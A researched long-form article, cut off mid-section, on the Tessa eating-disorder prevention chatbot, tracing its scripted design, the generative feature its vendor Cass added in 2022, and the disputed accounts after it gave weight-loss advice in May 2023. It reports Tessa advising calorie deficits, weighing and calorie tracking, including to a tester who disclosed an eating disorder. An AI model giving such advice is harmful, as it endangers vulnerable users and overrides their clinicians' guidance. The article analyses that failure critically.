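# Cass and the generative AI change to the Tessa eating disorders chatbot

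## Who built Tessa, who ran it, and how the tested version worked

Tessa was a chatbot designed to prevent eating disorders. University researchers wrote the course it delivered, a San Francisco company called Cass ran the software, and the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, offered it to the public from February 2022. Later that year Cass added a feature that could compose new answers. In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in the eating disorder field, tried Tessa and received weight-loss advice, according to WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), a public radio report. NEDA took the chatbot down on May 30, less than a day after Maxwell sent the organization screenshots.

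### The researchers, the nonprofit and the company

Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, and C. Barr Taylor, a research faculty member at Palo Alto University in California, led the academic work. They started from Student Bodies, an older internet course based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on habits of thought and behaviour. The course worked better when a human moderator gave participants encouragement and feedback. But moderators cost money, and MDedge, a medical news outlet, reported that they spent more than 45 minutes with participants. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* that the team wanted software to take over part of the moderator's job so the course could reach many women cheaply.

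NEDA helped pay for this work. Fitzsimmons-Craft's team received NEDA funding in 2018, according to KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?*, and NEDA's Feeding Hope Fund later helped fund the clinical trial, along with two US federal health institutes and the Swedish Research Council. NEDA's online screening questionnaire also directed some participants to the researchers. When a volunteer's answers pointed to an existing eating disorder, the researchers gave her details of NEDA's treatment directory and helpline.

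Cass was founded in 2014, according to the company listing in Built In's *X2AI*, and was still called X2AI when the researchers worked with it. Its founder and chief executive, Michiel Rauws, is from the Netherlands. On the podcast FinThrive's *Healthcare Rethink*, he said that therapy had helped him and that he then became a peer support counsellor. He began to wonder whether an "AI assistant" could tell strangers what he kept telling friends and coworkers. He had also worked at IBM, and he said the company began as a research firm. The new name stands for "calm and safe space". The company uses it for both itself and its main chatbot in Cass' *mental health chatbots are here to help*, a page on the old X2AI website.

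That main chatbot was previously called Tess, which is easy to confuse with Tessa. It offered general mental health support. In *Using Psychological Artificial Intelligence (Tess) to Relieve Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety*, Fulmer, Joerin, Rauws and colleagues (2018) gave 50 students access to Tess for two or four weeks and gave 24 others an electronic book about depression. Anxiety fell significantly in both Tess groups, and depression in the two-week group. The trial was small and tested a different product, so it is not evidence about Tessa's effects, but the paper's description of the software is useful. Tess replied with prewritten statements that mental health professionals had reviewed, and it sorted users' feedback as positive, negative or neutral. It ran on a platform that the company could load with different content for each customer.

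Some of those customers had very different aims from NEDA's. X2AI named two hospital systems, Nemours Children's Health System and Radboudumc, in *Mental Health Chatbot, Tess, delivers on-demand support to Clinicians and Patients*. There, Tess helped staff follow patients' goals in prediabetes, diabetes and weight management. Advice that suits such a patient can harm a person with an eating disorder, so it was very important to keep each customer's content suited to its own users.

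It is not entirely clear what became of the company. In *SERIES*, Rakers, van de Vijver and colleagues (2023) list Rauws's affiliation as Cass in San Francisco and describe a Cass service for Syrian refugees in Lebanon. In *Correction*, a notice amending the Tess trial, Fulmer (2026) stated that X2AI Inc. "is no longer in business" and that the trial's chat transcripts no longer exist. The notice does not mention Cass or specify whether the whole business closed or only the company under its old name.

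Published accounts also differ on who "developed" Tessa. Chan and colleagues credit X2AI with the chatbot and use a separate name, Body Positive, for the programme they wrote themselves. News reports tend to credit the researchers with Tessa as a whole. The difference reflects how the work was divided, with the researchers writing the course text and X2AI supplying the software that determined when to send it, along with some text of its own.

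### How a conversation ran

The version that the researchers tested was a rule-based chatbot, which used fixed rules to choose from replies written in advance. Users reached it through Facebook Messenger or by text message, and those enrolled in the research typed in an ID number. The introduction covered privacy, the procedure in a crisis and the chatbot's limits, and included a warning that no person was moderating in real time and that some messages might seem off.

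Eight conversations followed in a fixed order, covering the ideal of a thin body, media literacy, the "4Cs" (comparisons, conversations, commercials and clothing), healthy eating, critical comments, exercise, bingeing, and maintaining progress. The researchers encouraged participants to complete two a week. Tessa sent one or a few messages, the user typed an answer, and the next part of the script arrived within seconds. The team aimed to keep messages to text-message length, with short ones under 80 characters and long ones under 160, and used pictures for material that would not fit.

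Tessa could vary its next message according to what the user typed, but only by choosing among replies the researchers had written. A proprietary algorithm in the company's software classified the tone of each answer as positive, negative or unsure, and the researchers could write a different reply for each. For example, one prompt challenged users to post an unretouched photo of themselves with a proud caption. Tessa congratulated users who agreed and suggested that those who declined share the picture only with close friends. Chan and colleagues record a case in which the algorithm chose wrongly and users who had answered "No, sorry" received the congratulations.

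Besides this script, Tessa had functions that were part of X2AI's shared software, not Body Positive. Keywords and symbols triggered them. The word "Unsubscribe" stopped reminders, and a question mark made the software treat a message as a question. Swearing prompted a request to continue respectfully. Certain phrases about self-harm started a crisis module, which referred the user to a hotline.

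These functions sometimes interrupted the course at the wrong moment. One user, answering a prompt about negative body talk, said they wanted to move on because "I'm only hurting myself with these conversations". The words "hurting myself" triggered the crisis module, which asked about suicide. The exchange then looped for ten more lines, until the user typed "I broke the bot", left and did not return. Another user planned to "change the subject" when such talk came up, and the software treated the phrase as a command to leave the conversation. The researchers responded by disabling triggers unrelated to Body Positive. They kept the crisis module, which started nine times during the study, because they considered a false alarm less risky than a missed emergency.

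Even in the tested version, the text on a user's screen came from two places. The researchers could switch off some platform functions but had not designed them, and they discovered several of the clashes only by reading what had already happened to users.

### Questions outside the script

When users asked something that nobody had written an answer to, Tessa sent a stock reply such as "I don't have an answer to that yet", and sometimes repeated the previous prompt. The team later rewrote these replies to be more open about the chatbot's limits and to steer the user back to the course. In one new version, Tessa said it was "not sure how to best answer that question right now" and then asked the user to respond to the earlier message.

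Tessa did not always respond to a question with a stock reply. After a passage about noticing fullness, one user asked whether to eat when hungry or to have three meals and two snacks a day, and pointed out that these were different things. Tessa then sent the next item in its script, a picture of a "hunger scale". This was little help with a sensible question, but the user also received no dietary advice beyond what the researchers had written, as they intended. "A.I. isn't ready for this population," Fitzsimmons-Craft told the reporter whose story WYSU carried, "and so all of the responses were pre-programmed." Judging by its name, the generative feature Cass later added, which the company called an "enhanced question and answer feature", was meant to handle questions the script did not answer.

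### What the transcripts revealed

Prewritten text could also do harm. The evidence comes from the researchers' own development study of 2,409 people who used the chatbot between September 2019 and the end of May 2020. Only 210 of them came through the screening survey. The other 2,199 came through social media, some anonymously, so the researchers could not describe the whole group by age or background.

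Together these users sent 52,129 comments. From December 2019 seven of the authors, a group of mental health professionals and supervised students, divided up the transcripts every month and looked for technical faults, unsuitable replies and conversations that did not flow. Each read 4,000 to 5,000 lines a month, which took up to two hours. The whole team then discussed the problems and agreed on new wording. The reading took no more than 60 hours over six months, not counting eight one-hour meetings and the time needed to make the changes.

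The most troubling errors involved praise. The team had scripted cheerful responses to keep users going, assuming that most answers would merit praise. One prompt asked the user to write about a time when she "felt best" about her body. A user answered, "When I was underweight and could see my bones". Tessa called it "awesome" that she could recognise a moment of confidence and promised to work on "making you feel this good more often". When another prompt asked for a small healthy eating goal, a user wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa invited the user to "pat yourself on the back".

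The team replaced most of the generic praise with neutral wording and used the tone-sorting algorithm to send a different message to users who sounded distressed. After the change, the chatbot would have thanked a user who typed "Don't eat" for thinking about the question. KFF Health News later cited the original exchange as a warning sign that the chatbot still missed after the researchers' fixes. This is slightly unfair because the team did change the wording, but the criticism is fair in substance, since Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the new reply still didn't address the user's plan not to eat.

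Prompts that began "think about" had led some users to type only "done", so the team changed them to "please share with me". Other problems included loops, lost ID numbers and misdirected conversations, many of which needed X2AI's engineers. The researchers could edit the script and fix minor bugs themselves through an authoring tool, and they met X2AI regularly about the rest.

One fault, relevant to what happened in 2022, appeared after the team added a system-wide reminder in mid-January 2020 for people who had not entered an ID. The change broke the opt-out function, so users who typed "STOP" kept receiving messages. The team found such faults by reading transcripts. Chan and colleagues concluded that even a finished programme needs regular review, since a later change can introduce new problems.

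The team reported finding only several minor errors in 26,305 lines of user comments from March 10, 2020 onward, and said none of them harmed the user's experience. This evidence is limited because the reviewers had no scoring guide, nobody measured whether they agreed with one another, and they were judging a script that their own team had written. The study also did not test whether the new wording made the programme more effective or kept users from leaving. It does show that a small team could read the conversations closely, month after month, and act on what it found.

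The researchers called Tessa a "hybrid model", a rule-based chatbot with features of artificial intelligence, because X2AI's platform included suicide detection and sorted replies by tone. They also wrote that if Body Positive proved effective and many people used it, the transcripts could be used as examples to train an AI-driven chatbot capable of "a better conversation". Generative AI, meaning software that composes new text, was therefore part of their long-term thinking, but as a later stage, after an evaluation and the collection of many conversations. The team's more recent work has stayed with fixed text. WashU's *Eating disorder chat tool could improve access to care* describes a new chatbot for people with eating disorders as "a closed system" of expert-written conversations, hosted by a different company, Wysa.

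### The randomised trial

The main evidence that Body Positive helped anyone is a trial in the *International Journal of Eating Disorders*, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues, 2021). The researchers randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot or a waiting list and followed them for six months. According to MDedge, the groups had 352 and 348 women, and the average age was 21. About 85 per cent of the women were white.

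The trial's two main targets were concern about weight and shape, and "thin-ideal internalization", the degree to which a woman has adopted thinness as her own standard. The table also shows the secondary outcomes. Here *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and a negative value means a larger fall in the chatbot group.

| Outcome | At 3 months | At 6 months |
|---|---|---|
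| Weight and shape concerns | *d* = −0.20 (*p* = .03) | *d* = −0.19 (*p* = .04) |
| Thin-ideal internalisation | No difference | No difference |
| Overall eating disorder symptoms | *d* = −0.29 (*p* = .003) | No significant difference |
| Depression and anxiety | No difference | No difference |
| Odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder, chatbot against waiting list | 2.37 times as high (95% interval 1.37 to 4.11) | 2.13 times as high (95% interval 1.26 to 3.59) |

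An effect of 0.2 is small by the usual conventions, and only one of the two main targets changed. The last row is more striking, but it gives a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If, hypothetically, 90 per cent of the waiting-list group had stayed well, odds 2.37 times as high would mean that about 95.5 per cent of the chatbot group had. That would still be a worthwhile gain for a cheap automated programme. Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues write cautiously that the chatbot "may reduce" the onset of eating disorders.

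These results show how the programme compares with nothing, but not with another kind of help, because the comparison group was on a waiting list. For that reason, Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist at Columbia University who sat on NEDA's board, called the design "very preliminary" in comments to MDedge.

Body Positive was for women aged 18 to 30 who did not yet have an eating disorder. Chan and colleagues describe a screening process that admitted those who scored at least 47 out of 100 on a questionnaire about weight concerns and excluded anyone who screened positive for a clinical or subclinical eating disorder. The screen detected about 90 per cent of anorexia cases but only 55 per cent of purging disorder cases, so some women who were already ill may have got through. The researchers did not set out to learn how the programme would affect people with eating disorders.

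### From the trial to NEDA's website

Fitzsimmons-Craft told MDedge that NEDA had agreed to offer Tessa to website visitors who screened as being at high risk and also to those who screened positive for an eating disorder. The researchers had been referring people who screened positive elsewhere. She called it "the fastest research-to-practice translation I've ever seen" and hoped for a launch in the week of February 21, 2022, to coincide with National Eating Disorders Week. Tessa went live on the NEDA site that month, according to the technology news outlet VentureBeat. Cass ran it as a free service, and NEDA counted 5,289 users by the end of May 2023.

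Tessa drew little outside attention until NEDA closed its helpline, which had run for more than 20 years. On March 31, 2023, four days after helpline staff notified NEDA that they had voted to unionise, its board chair told them on a recorded call that the service would wind down, with "a transition to Tessa" around June 1, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. NEDA denied that the closure was connected to the union and cited a surge in crisis calls and its legal liability. Its chief executive, Liz Thompson, later told VentureBeat that the chatbot was never a replacement for the helpline.

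## The generative feature Cass added in 2022 and what it did to the answers

When NEDA told its helpline staff in March 2023 about a transition to Tessa, the chatbot on its website was no longer the one the researchers had tested. Rauws said Cass had added an AI component to its chatbots, including Tessa, in 2022, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023). In a story that WYSU carried, he said this was part of a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used a generative model.

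The exact date of the change is unclear. The Wall Street Journal put it later in the year, after the February launch, and a broadcast version of the WYSU story, from Connecticut Public (2023), said only "at some point in the last year". The broadcast also said that Tessa gained the ability to "learn from new data". That could mean that Cass trained the model further on users' conversations, or only that the software could look things up in a collection of documents, and Cass has not said which.

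### The safeguards Rauws described

Rauws told The Wall Street Journal that the feature had "performed really well" in most cases. He said Cass had restricted its data to authoritative sources, included disclaimers with the AI-generated answers, and fixed flaws in less than an hour when users pointed them out.

Authoritative sources protect users from crank advice, but they can still supply sound advice that is wrong for a particular user. An earlier Wall Street Journal story reported that doctors considered what Tessa said in May 2023 wrong for someone with a disorder such as anorexia, but generally safe for people who need to lose weight for health reasons. Tessa's answers could therefore have come from reputable guidance on weight loss.

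Tessa recommended consulting a healthcare provider and warned against rapid weight loss, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot*, which summarises a Washington Post report. But it still gave diet advice alongside these cautions.

Quick repairs help only once someone has noticed and reported a fault, which people with eating disorders may not do. In *Private Yet Social*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 26 people with eating disorders use a chatbot for ten days. It ran on a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. Some of its replies were inappropriate for the participants, but none of them questioned those replies, partly because they trusted the chatbot. The study was small and did not test Tessa, but its result is a reason not to rely on users to catch errors. The people who publicised Tessa's answers in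 May 2023 included a consultant, a psychologist and an employee of a treatment company, all of whom knew what to look for.

Cass has not published the model's name, launch date, instructions or list of sources, or any test of the feature on questions about eating disorders. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether the model failed to follow a suitable instruction or never had one.

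### "AI on a leash"

Rauws explained the company's design at greater length in his interview on *Healthcare Rethink*. FinThrive released the episode on July 12, 2023, about six weeks after NEDA took Tessa down. The recording date is unknown and Rauws did not mention Tessa or NEDA, so he may have been speaking before the trouble began.

Rauws told FinThrive's host that the system was "modular". It combined Cass's own algorithms, others the company had adapted from open-source libraries, and connections to outside models such as ChatGPT. Cass turned these on or off for each customer, depending partly on how much risk the customer would accept. Rauws thought a consumer brand, or a nonprofit that only helped people find resources, might accept a lot more risk than a health plan offering conversations about mental health.

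NEDA only partly fits this scheme. It was a nonprofit whose website directed people to resources, but Tessa talked to users about their bodies and their eating, which by Rauws's reasoning called for caution. If Cass could already switch components by customer in 2022, it could have given the generative feature to its other chatbots and left it off for Tessa. But Rauws described the design only as it stood at the time of the podcast, so Cass may have built the switches later.

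The podcast does not identify Tessa's model either. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and opened it to other companies' software only in March 2023. The feature Cass added in 2022 therefore probably started with a different model, though Cass could have changed the model later.

In the same interview Rauws described a principle he called "AI on a leash", meaning that a professional had approved everything the AI could say. A chatbot built this way "cannot go rogue at all", he said, because it was "just technically not feasible". The phrase comes from the company's own ethics paper, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Digital Health Organizations* (Joerin, Rauws and colleagues, 2020), which says that "in general" experienced professionals had approved every word or sentence in the chatbot's replies. The words "in general" allow for exceptions, which Rauws's podcast claim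 did not. The paper also promises that experts would review any adaptation before the company put it into use. That promise applies directly to an upgrade like the one in 2022, but Cass has not published such a review for the generative feature.

On the podcast, Rauws applied his claim that a professional had approved every possible reply only to the company's "existing systems". He treated what to do about new models "that can make up things" as a separate question. But Cass's existing systems already included a generative feature, which had been running in its chatbots since the previous year, and the claim was not true of that feature.

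A professional can read a whole script before launch, but could not have read Tessa's generated answers in advance, because a generative model writes each answer after the user's question arrives. A reviewer can usefully approve the sources, the instructions and a sample of answers to test questions beforehand, but the user still receives newly written text. To follow the principle literally, Cass would have had to hold back each generated answer until a professional had read it, and users would have lost the instant reply. Cass could also have had the model draft answers in advance and added the approved ones to the script, but that would have made Tessa a rule-based chatbot again.

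Automatic checks are a less strict way to control a chatbot's answers. In *Preventing Another Tessa*, Reddy and Reddy (2025) propose a filter that blocks questions about dieting before the model answers them. A second scan checks the finished answer for calorie targets and similar content before the user sees it. If either check fails or gives an unclear result, the software withholds the answer. The system caught every unsafe prompt in their tests, but these used synthetic conversations, and it may miss some prompts from real users, who are less predictable. Still, Tessa's answers in May 2023 contained the kind of figures that the second scan looks for, so if Cass had such a filter, it did not stop them.

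### One question through both versions

Suppose that a user in the middle of the healthy eating conversation types, "How can I lose weight safely?"

The tested version would have sent a stock reply or the next item in the course. The user would have learned nothing and might have been annoyed, but would not have received a diet plan.

Cass has not published a description of how the upgraded chatbot handles questions, so this account is a reconstruction from Rauws's remarks. When the software finds nothing suitable in the script, it passes the question to the generative model, probably with some material from the restricted sources. The model composes an answer to the question as the user worded it. The software then sends the answer, which includes a disclaimer, without any professional having read it. Requests for more detail take the same route, so the conversation can continue for as long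 as the user keeps asking, and none of it is part of the course that the researchers wrote.

The answer then depends largely on what else the model received with the question. If its instructions left out that users of this website might have eating disorders, it would probably answer as it would for any adult who wanted to lose weight. It would probably do the same if a user mentioned an eating disorder early in the conversation but the software passed on only the latest message.

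### The conversations of May 2023

Sharon Maxwell began by asking Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa's list included resources for "healthy eating habits", WYSU reported. When she asked for details, Tessa soon gave her tips on losing weight. Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?* says Tessa gave an "unequivocal yes" on weight loss and recommended approaching it with "a balanced and realistic mindset". The exchange lasted 35 minutes, according to The Wall Street Journal, whose reporters reviewed her screenshots. Tessa recommended that she track her calories and weigh herself regularly, and gave her a target rate of weight loss.

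Maxwell acknowledged that the advice might sound harmless to most people, but said its focus on weight loss feeds the illness in someone with an eating disorder. Counting and weighing are often already part of the disorder, and the advice to do both came from a chatbot on an eating disorders charity's website.

Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, gave Tessa a harder test. According to the Daily Dot, an online news outlet, she told Tessa that she had gained a lot of weight and hated her body, and that her therapist had advised her against losing weight because she had an eating disorder. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of accounts of AI failures, she also said that her doctor wanted her to lose weight, and she asked whether Tessa could help. Tessa answered, "Yes, there are healthy ways to lose weight that won't harm your health."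 It then explained what a safe rate of weight loss and a safe daily calorie deficit would be.

Conason's conversation is stronger evidence than Maxwell's. Maxwell mentioned eating disorders in a general question, and software could have missed that she might be asking for herself. Conason disclosed the disorder and the therapist's advice in the same message as her request, so Tessa did not need earlier messages to identify the reason to refuse. It still answered the request, without addressing the disorder or the advice.

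A third tester, Jamie Drago, who worked for an eating disorder treatment company, showed the Daily Dot a similar recommendation to cut calories. The three women received nearly identical advice, which makes a one-off error unlikely and suggests that Tessa usually answered questions about losing weight this way.

The evidence that the generative feature wrote these answers is good but indirect. The researchers say they scripted no such answers, and Rauws brought up the weight-loss advice while explaining the disclaimers on AI-generated answers. But Cass has released no logs showing which part of its software produced each sentence. The missing logs matter because the company blamed prewritten text for an earlier complaint about Tessa, from October 2022.

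### The "bad actors" explanation

Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, at first gave a different explanation. Relying on information from Cass, she told VentureBeat that Tessa had seen a 600 per cent surge in traffic the week before, with signs of "nefarious activity from bad actors trying to trick Tessa". Even so, she said, only 0.1 per cent of more than 25,000 messages had been "off messaging". Rauws repeated the explanation in HuffPost's *The National Eating Disorders Association Disabled Its Chatbot* (2023), but thanked the people who had tested Tessa "out of concern", apologised, and said that even one such message was too many.

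Traffic probably did rise steeply. National news coverage of the helpline's closure had begun on May 24, and Maxwell said it led her to try the chatbot. Some visitors may well have tried to trick Tessa, but neither Cass nor NEDA has published an example, and the conversations that became public contain no tricks. Maxwell and Conason tested Tessa by asking plain questions that a person with an eating disorder might ask. Cass told The Wall Street Journal that the new visitors had peppered Tessa with questions about weight loss and healthy eating, and that some received dieting recommendations. Such questions are ordinary on an eating disorders website. Reddy and Reddy also conclude that no malicious actor was involved in the failure, though they relied on press reports and had no transcripts of their own.

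The explanation is also weak because a user who tricked the tested version could have obtained only a badly chosen piece of prewritten text. Thompson told HuffPost that Tessa had been "attacked and somehow was able to go off the pre-approved programmed responses". An attacker typing into the chat window could have obtained a newly composed diet plan only if the software could already compose one, and Cass had given it that ability the year before.

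The error rate is also less reassuring than it sounds. About 25 messages make up 0.1 per cent of 25,000, but that total presumably includes greetings, course prompts and thanks, which carried little risk of diet advice. For users who asked about weight, the relevant rate is the share of replies to such questions that were bad. Neither organisation said how many of those replies there were. If, hypothetically, there were 500, 25 bad ones would be 5 per cent, and if there were only 50, half would have been bad.

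It is also unclear how Cass decided that a message was off-message, or how many people received the 25 messages. A single long conversation like Maxwell's could account for several of them. According to another report in the AI Incident Database, outsiders cannot tell how many users received harmful replies. The three published tests do not provide a rate either, since people are more likely to post screenshots of bad answers than of good ones. Thompson told HuffPost that NEDA did not consider harmful messages acceptable even 0.1 per cent of the time.

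### What the trial could still support

After the weight-loss advice became public, Thompson pointed to the randomised trial, according to Becker's Behavioral Health. The trial provided evidence only about the scripted programme.

Sharp, Torous and West made this objection in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* (August 2023). They argued that nobody can assume that results from a rule-based chatbot will carry over to an AI chatbot, or that an AI chatbot will perform the same after a software upgrade. They thought both problems had probably contributed to Tessa's answers. They also asked whether other groups of patients are at risk if the same AI supports other health services. That question has some force because Cass had added the component to its chatbots generally.

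Their main argument is hard to dispute. A trial measures what happens to people who receive a particular treatment, and after the upgrade some of Tessa's users received something else. The results might still have applied to a woman who worked through the eight conversations without asking anything outside the script, but they were not evidence about the answers the generative feature composed. The trial had also excluded people who already had eating disorders, whom diet advice was most likely to harm.

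Sharp and colleagues are less convincing when they say that Tessa was never "truly rule-based". They point out that it used a proprietary AI algorithm, and they cite a reply from the development study. A user had written of hating their appearance and having no friends, and Tessa answered, "Keep on recognising your great qualities!" A person had written that reply in advance, and the software sent it at the wrong moment, a mistake that a chatbot with no AI can also make. The researchers could find such a reply in the transcripts and rewrite it, as they did with much of their generic praise, but they could not have rewritten a sentence that a model composed once, for one user.

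Later writers have often treated the scripted and generative versions as one. *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 commentary, presents the suspended chatbot as proof that AI models can fail even after validation in randomised trials, but no trial had validated the generative feature. Choi and colleagues treat Tessa as a chatbot built on a large language model, and write that NEDA deployed it after recognising the potential of such models. That cannot be right, because the chatbot NEDA launched was scripted. Their description may fit the software that Maxwell encountered in May 2023, although Cass has never confirmed what kind of generative model it used.

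Reddy and Reddy make the opposite mistake. They state that Tessa "was not a GenAI chatbot (it was a scripted flow)", which was true at the launch but conflicts with what Rauws told reporters about the 2022 upgrade. This error leads them to attribute the harmful advice partly to "harmful templates" and scripts from the vendor. Tessa composed its answer to Conason when she asked, rather than repeating diet tips that somebody had written, so a reviewer who read every line of Body Positive in May 2023 would not have found it.

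## Who knew and who approved: the accounts of NEDA, Cass and the researchers

Nobody disputes that Cass added the generative feature. NEDA and Cass disagree about whether Cass had permission, but their statements do not fully address the same question. NEDA has talked mostly about what it knew, and Cass about what the contract allowed.

### The three accounts

Liz Thompson maintained that Cass had acted alone. In an email quoted in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), she wrote that nobody had told NEDA about the upgrade and that NEDA "would not have approved" it. She told The Wall Street Journal, "We were not consulted about that and we did not authorize that." NEDA had thought Tessa was still running on the original closed system, which could send only prewritten replies. According to TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight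 Loss Advice*, Thompson also said that Cass's agreement was to run Body Positive "with zero opportunity for generative programming".

Michigan Public reported Michiel Rauws as saying that the change was part of NEDA's contract, and The Wall Street Journal reported him as saying that Cass had followed the contract's terms. The first claim suggests that the contract provided for an upgrade like this, while the second requires only that the contract didn't rule it out. In neither report did Rauws say that Cass had told NEDA about the feature.

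Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft talked mainly about what her team had built. She said that Tessa, "by design", "couldn't go off the rails". She had said nearly the same thing in the present tense in the May 2023 helpline story that WHYY carried, when the generative feature had already been running for months. After the diet advice became public, she said in Wired's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023) that she did not know how it had got into the chatbot's repertoire. She later read Sharon Maxwell's conversation with Tessa and guessed that a bug, or "a feature turned on" in the system, had given Tessa abilities like ChatGPT's, as reported in WMAR's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'*.

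Nobody directly said in these remarks whether Cass told the researchers about the change. But probably nobody had told her about the upgrade, since she would hardly have described Tessa as she did in May, or guessed at a bug afterwards, if she had known. C. Barr Taylor, who led the academic work with her, seems to have made no public statement about this.

### How NEDA's explanation changed

Thompson's account of an unauthorised upgrade took about ten days to emerge. A few days before Maxwell's complaint, Sarah Chase, NEDA's vice president of communications and marketing, was still telling reporters that Tessa "can't go off script" and "isn't learning as it goes", according to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline to Replace Human Staff With AI Chatbot*. On May 29, 2023, Maxwell described Tessa's advice on Instagram, and Chase commented, "This is a flat out lie." The Daily Dot's *‘This robot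 causes harm’* (2023) reported the comment the next day. After Maxwell produced screenshots, Chase briefly apologised, then deleted her comments, according to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong* (2023).

On May 30, NEDA said on Instagram that Tessa "may have given information that was harmful and unrelated to the program". The same day, Thompson told The Daily Dot that Tessa was "not a highly functional AI system" and that NEDA wanted to understand and fix the "bug". She also said that NEDA had not seen this kind of response "until yesterday", according to Vice's *Eating Disorder Helpline Disables Chatbot for 'Harmful' Responses After Firing Human Staff* (2023).

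Later that week she blamed an attack. In VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023), she called Tessa a "closed product" and passed on Cass's report of bad actors. Around the start of June, she told HuffPost that someone had "attacked" the chatbot.

By June 4, Thompson was "waiting for an explanation" from Cass of how the advice had entered "a closed program", according to The New York Times' *A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its ‘Harmful’ Focus on Weight Loss* (2023). Rauws acknowledged in a June 7 email to the newspaper that "this feature" had sometimes departed from guidelines. The Wall Street Journal reported the 2022 upgrade the same week, with Thompson's statement that NEDA had not authorised it. Michigan Public's June 8 story added her statement that Cass had never told NEDA about the change. Connecticut Public's *Eating disorder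 helpline takes down chatbot after it gave weight loss advice*, the broadcast version from the same day, reported that NEDA was grateful to Maxwell, whose report a NEDA spokesperson had called a lie ten days earlier.

These changes do not necessarily mean that NEDA was hiding something. Until June 4, all its statements were based on the belief that Tessa could send only prewritten replies, and only its explanation of how such a chatbot had given diet advice changed. Chase's denial makes sense if she held that belief, though she should have asked for the screenshots before accusing Maxwell of lying. The attack theory came from Cass. If Thompson had known about the generative feature on May 30, telling a reporter that Tessa was not a highly functional AI system would have been reckless, because Cass could have contradicted her.

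This supports Thompson's account but does not prove it. NEDA was under heavy criticism for closing its helpline and had an interest in blaming its vendor. It was also careless with facts in its early statements. On May 30 Thompson said that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa, and within days the number was 5,289.

Rauws's explanation changed too. He did not answer Wired's questions about the advice, and his statement to HuffPost blamed bad actors without mentioning a generative feature. Thompson told TheWrap he had also said that Cass was "still trying to determine how a closed system allowed this type of content" to reach users. The remark is second-hand, but if Thompson quoted him correctly, Cass's chief executive was calling Tessa a closed system months after his company had given it the ability to compose answers. He may not yet have checked which part of the software was responsible,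 or he may have meant only that Cass had restricted the feature's sources. Even so, if Cass was still describing Tessa as closed after the takedown, it is more plausible that NEDA thought it was.

### The complaint of October 2022

In Business Insider's *Eating disorder helpline that reportedly planned to fire its human staff* (2023), Thompson said that NEDA had seen none of "the kinds of messages or issues reported on Monday" with any earlier user. This is true only if read narrowly, because NEDA had forwarded an earlier complaint in October 2022. It came from Monika Ostroff, who headed a Massachusetts organisation called the Multi-Service Eating Disorders Association. In her screenshots, Tessa advised her to avoid "unhealthy" foods and to eat fruit or another healthy snack between meals instead of "a bag of chips", Michigan Public reported.

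Tessa did not mention calories or losing weight to Ostroff, so Thompson could argue that this was a different problem from the one Maxwell reported. But Ostroff saw the advice as an example of "diet culture", and one might have expected a specialist organisation to see the resemblance.

The advice quickly disappeared from Tessa after Ostroff's report, but who wrote it is still disputed. Rauws said it was "pre-scripted language, and not related to generative AI". Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not designed Tessa to offer it and that it was not in their original programme. Both accounts can be true if someone outside her team wrote the text.

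Cass had prewritten advice about food. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Depression*, a study of the company's earlier chatbot Tess, lists a "Depression diet" module of 27 messages that included eating tips. Fulmer and colleagues note that a health system had also adapted Tess for weight management. Text from such a module could have ended up in Tessa, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Ostroff thought NEDA might have written the advice itself or offered Tessa to the public without testing it.

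Rauws could also be wrong that the text was prewritten, since the generative feature may already have been running by October. But the wording slightly favours his explanation, because Tessa ended the advice with "Think you can do that?", which sounds like a scripted coaching question with a yes or no answer. A company can also easily delete a fixed message once someone points it out.

The complaint is therefore weak evidence that NEDA knew about generative AI, but better evidence that it had reason to ask who was writing Tessa's replies. If Cass told NEDA in 2022 what Rauws told reporters in 2023, that would have strengthened NEDA's belief that every reply came from a script. Body Positive included a conversation about healthy eating, so NEDA's staff may have taken the snack advice for a badly worded part of the course. Fitzsimmons-Craft could have told them that the advice was not part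 of the course. It is not known whether anyone at NEDA showed her the screenshots at the time.

### The complaint of early 2023

Rauws described another complaint, from earlier in 2023, and said that this time the problem was in the generative feature. NEDA notified Cass that an answer "fell outside their guidelines", and Cass dealt with it right away. He would not give Michigan Public's reporter any details, because Cass's privacy policy required approval from the person who had asked the question. Thompson said she did not know which event he meant.

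Both could be telling the truth. An employee could have reported one bad answer to Cass without the chief executive hearing about it, especially if Cass fixed it the same day. Rauws's account is harder to reconcile with Thompson's statement that NEDA had seen no similar messages from earlier users, although the answer may have broken a guideline unrelated to dieting.

If Cass replied that a generative model had composed the answer, then someone at NEDA knew about the feature months before Maxwell's conversation. Thompson might still have been unaware of the feature herself, but her statement that Cass never advised NEDA would be wrong. If Cass replied only that it had fixed the problem, the employee could easily have assumed that this was another faulty script, as in October.

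Rauws's privacy argument is a fair reason to withhold the user's question, but not to withhold the date of the complaint or a copy of Cass's own reply with anything about the user removed.

### What the contract allowed

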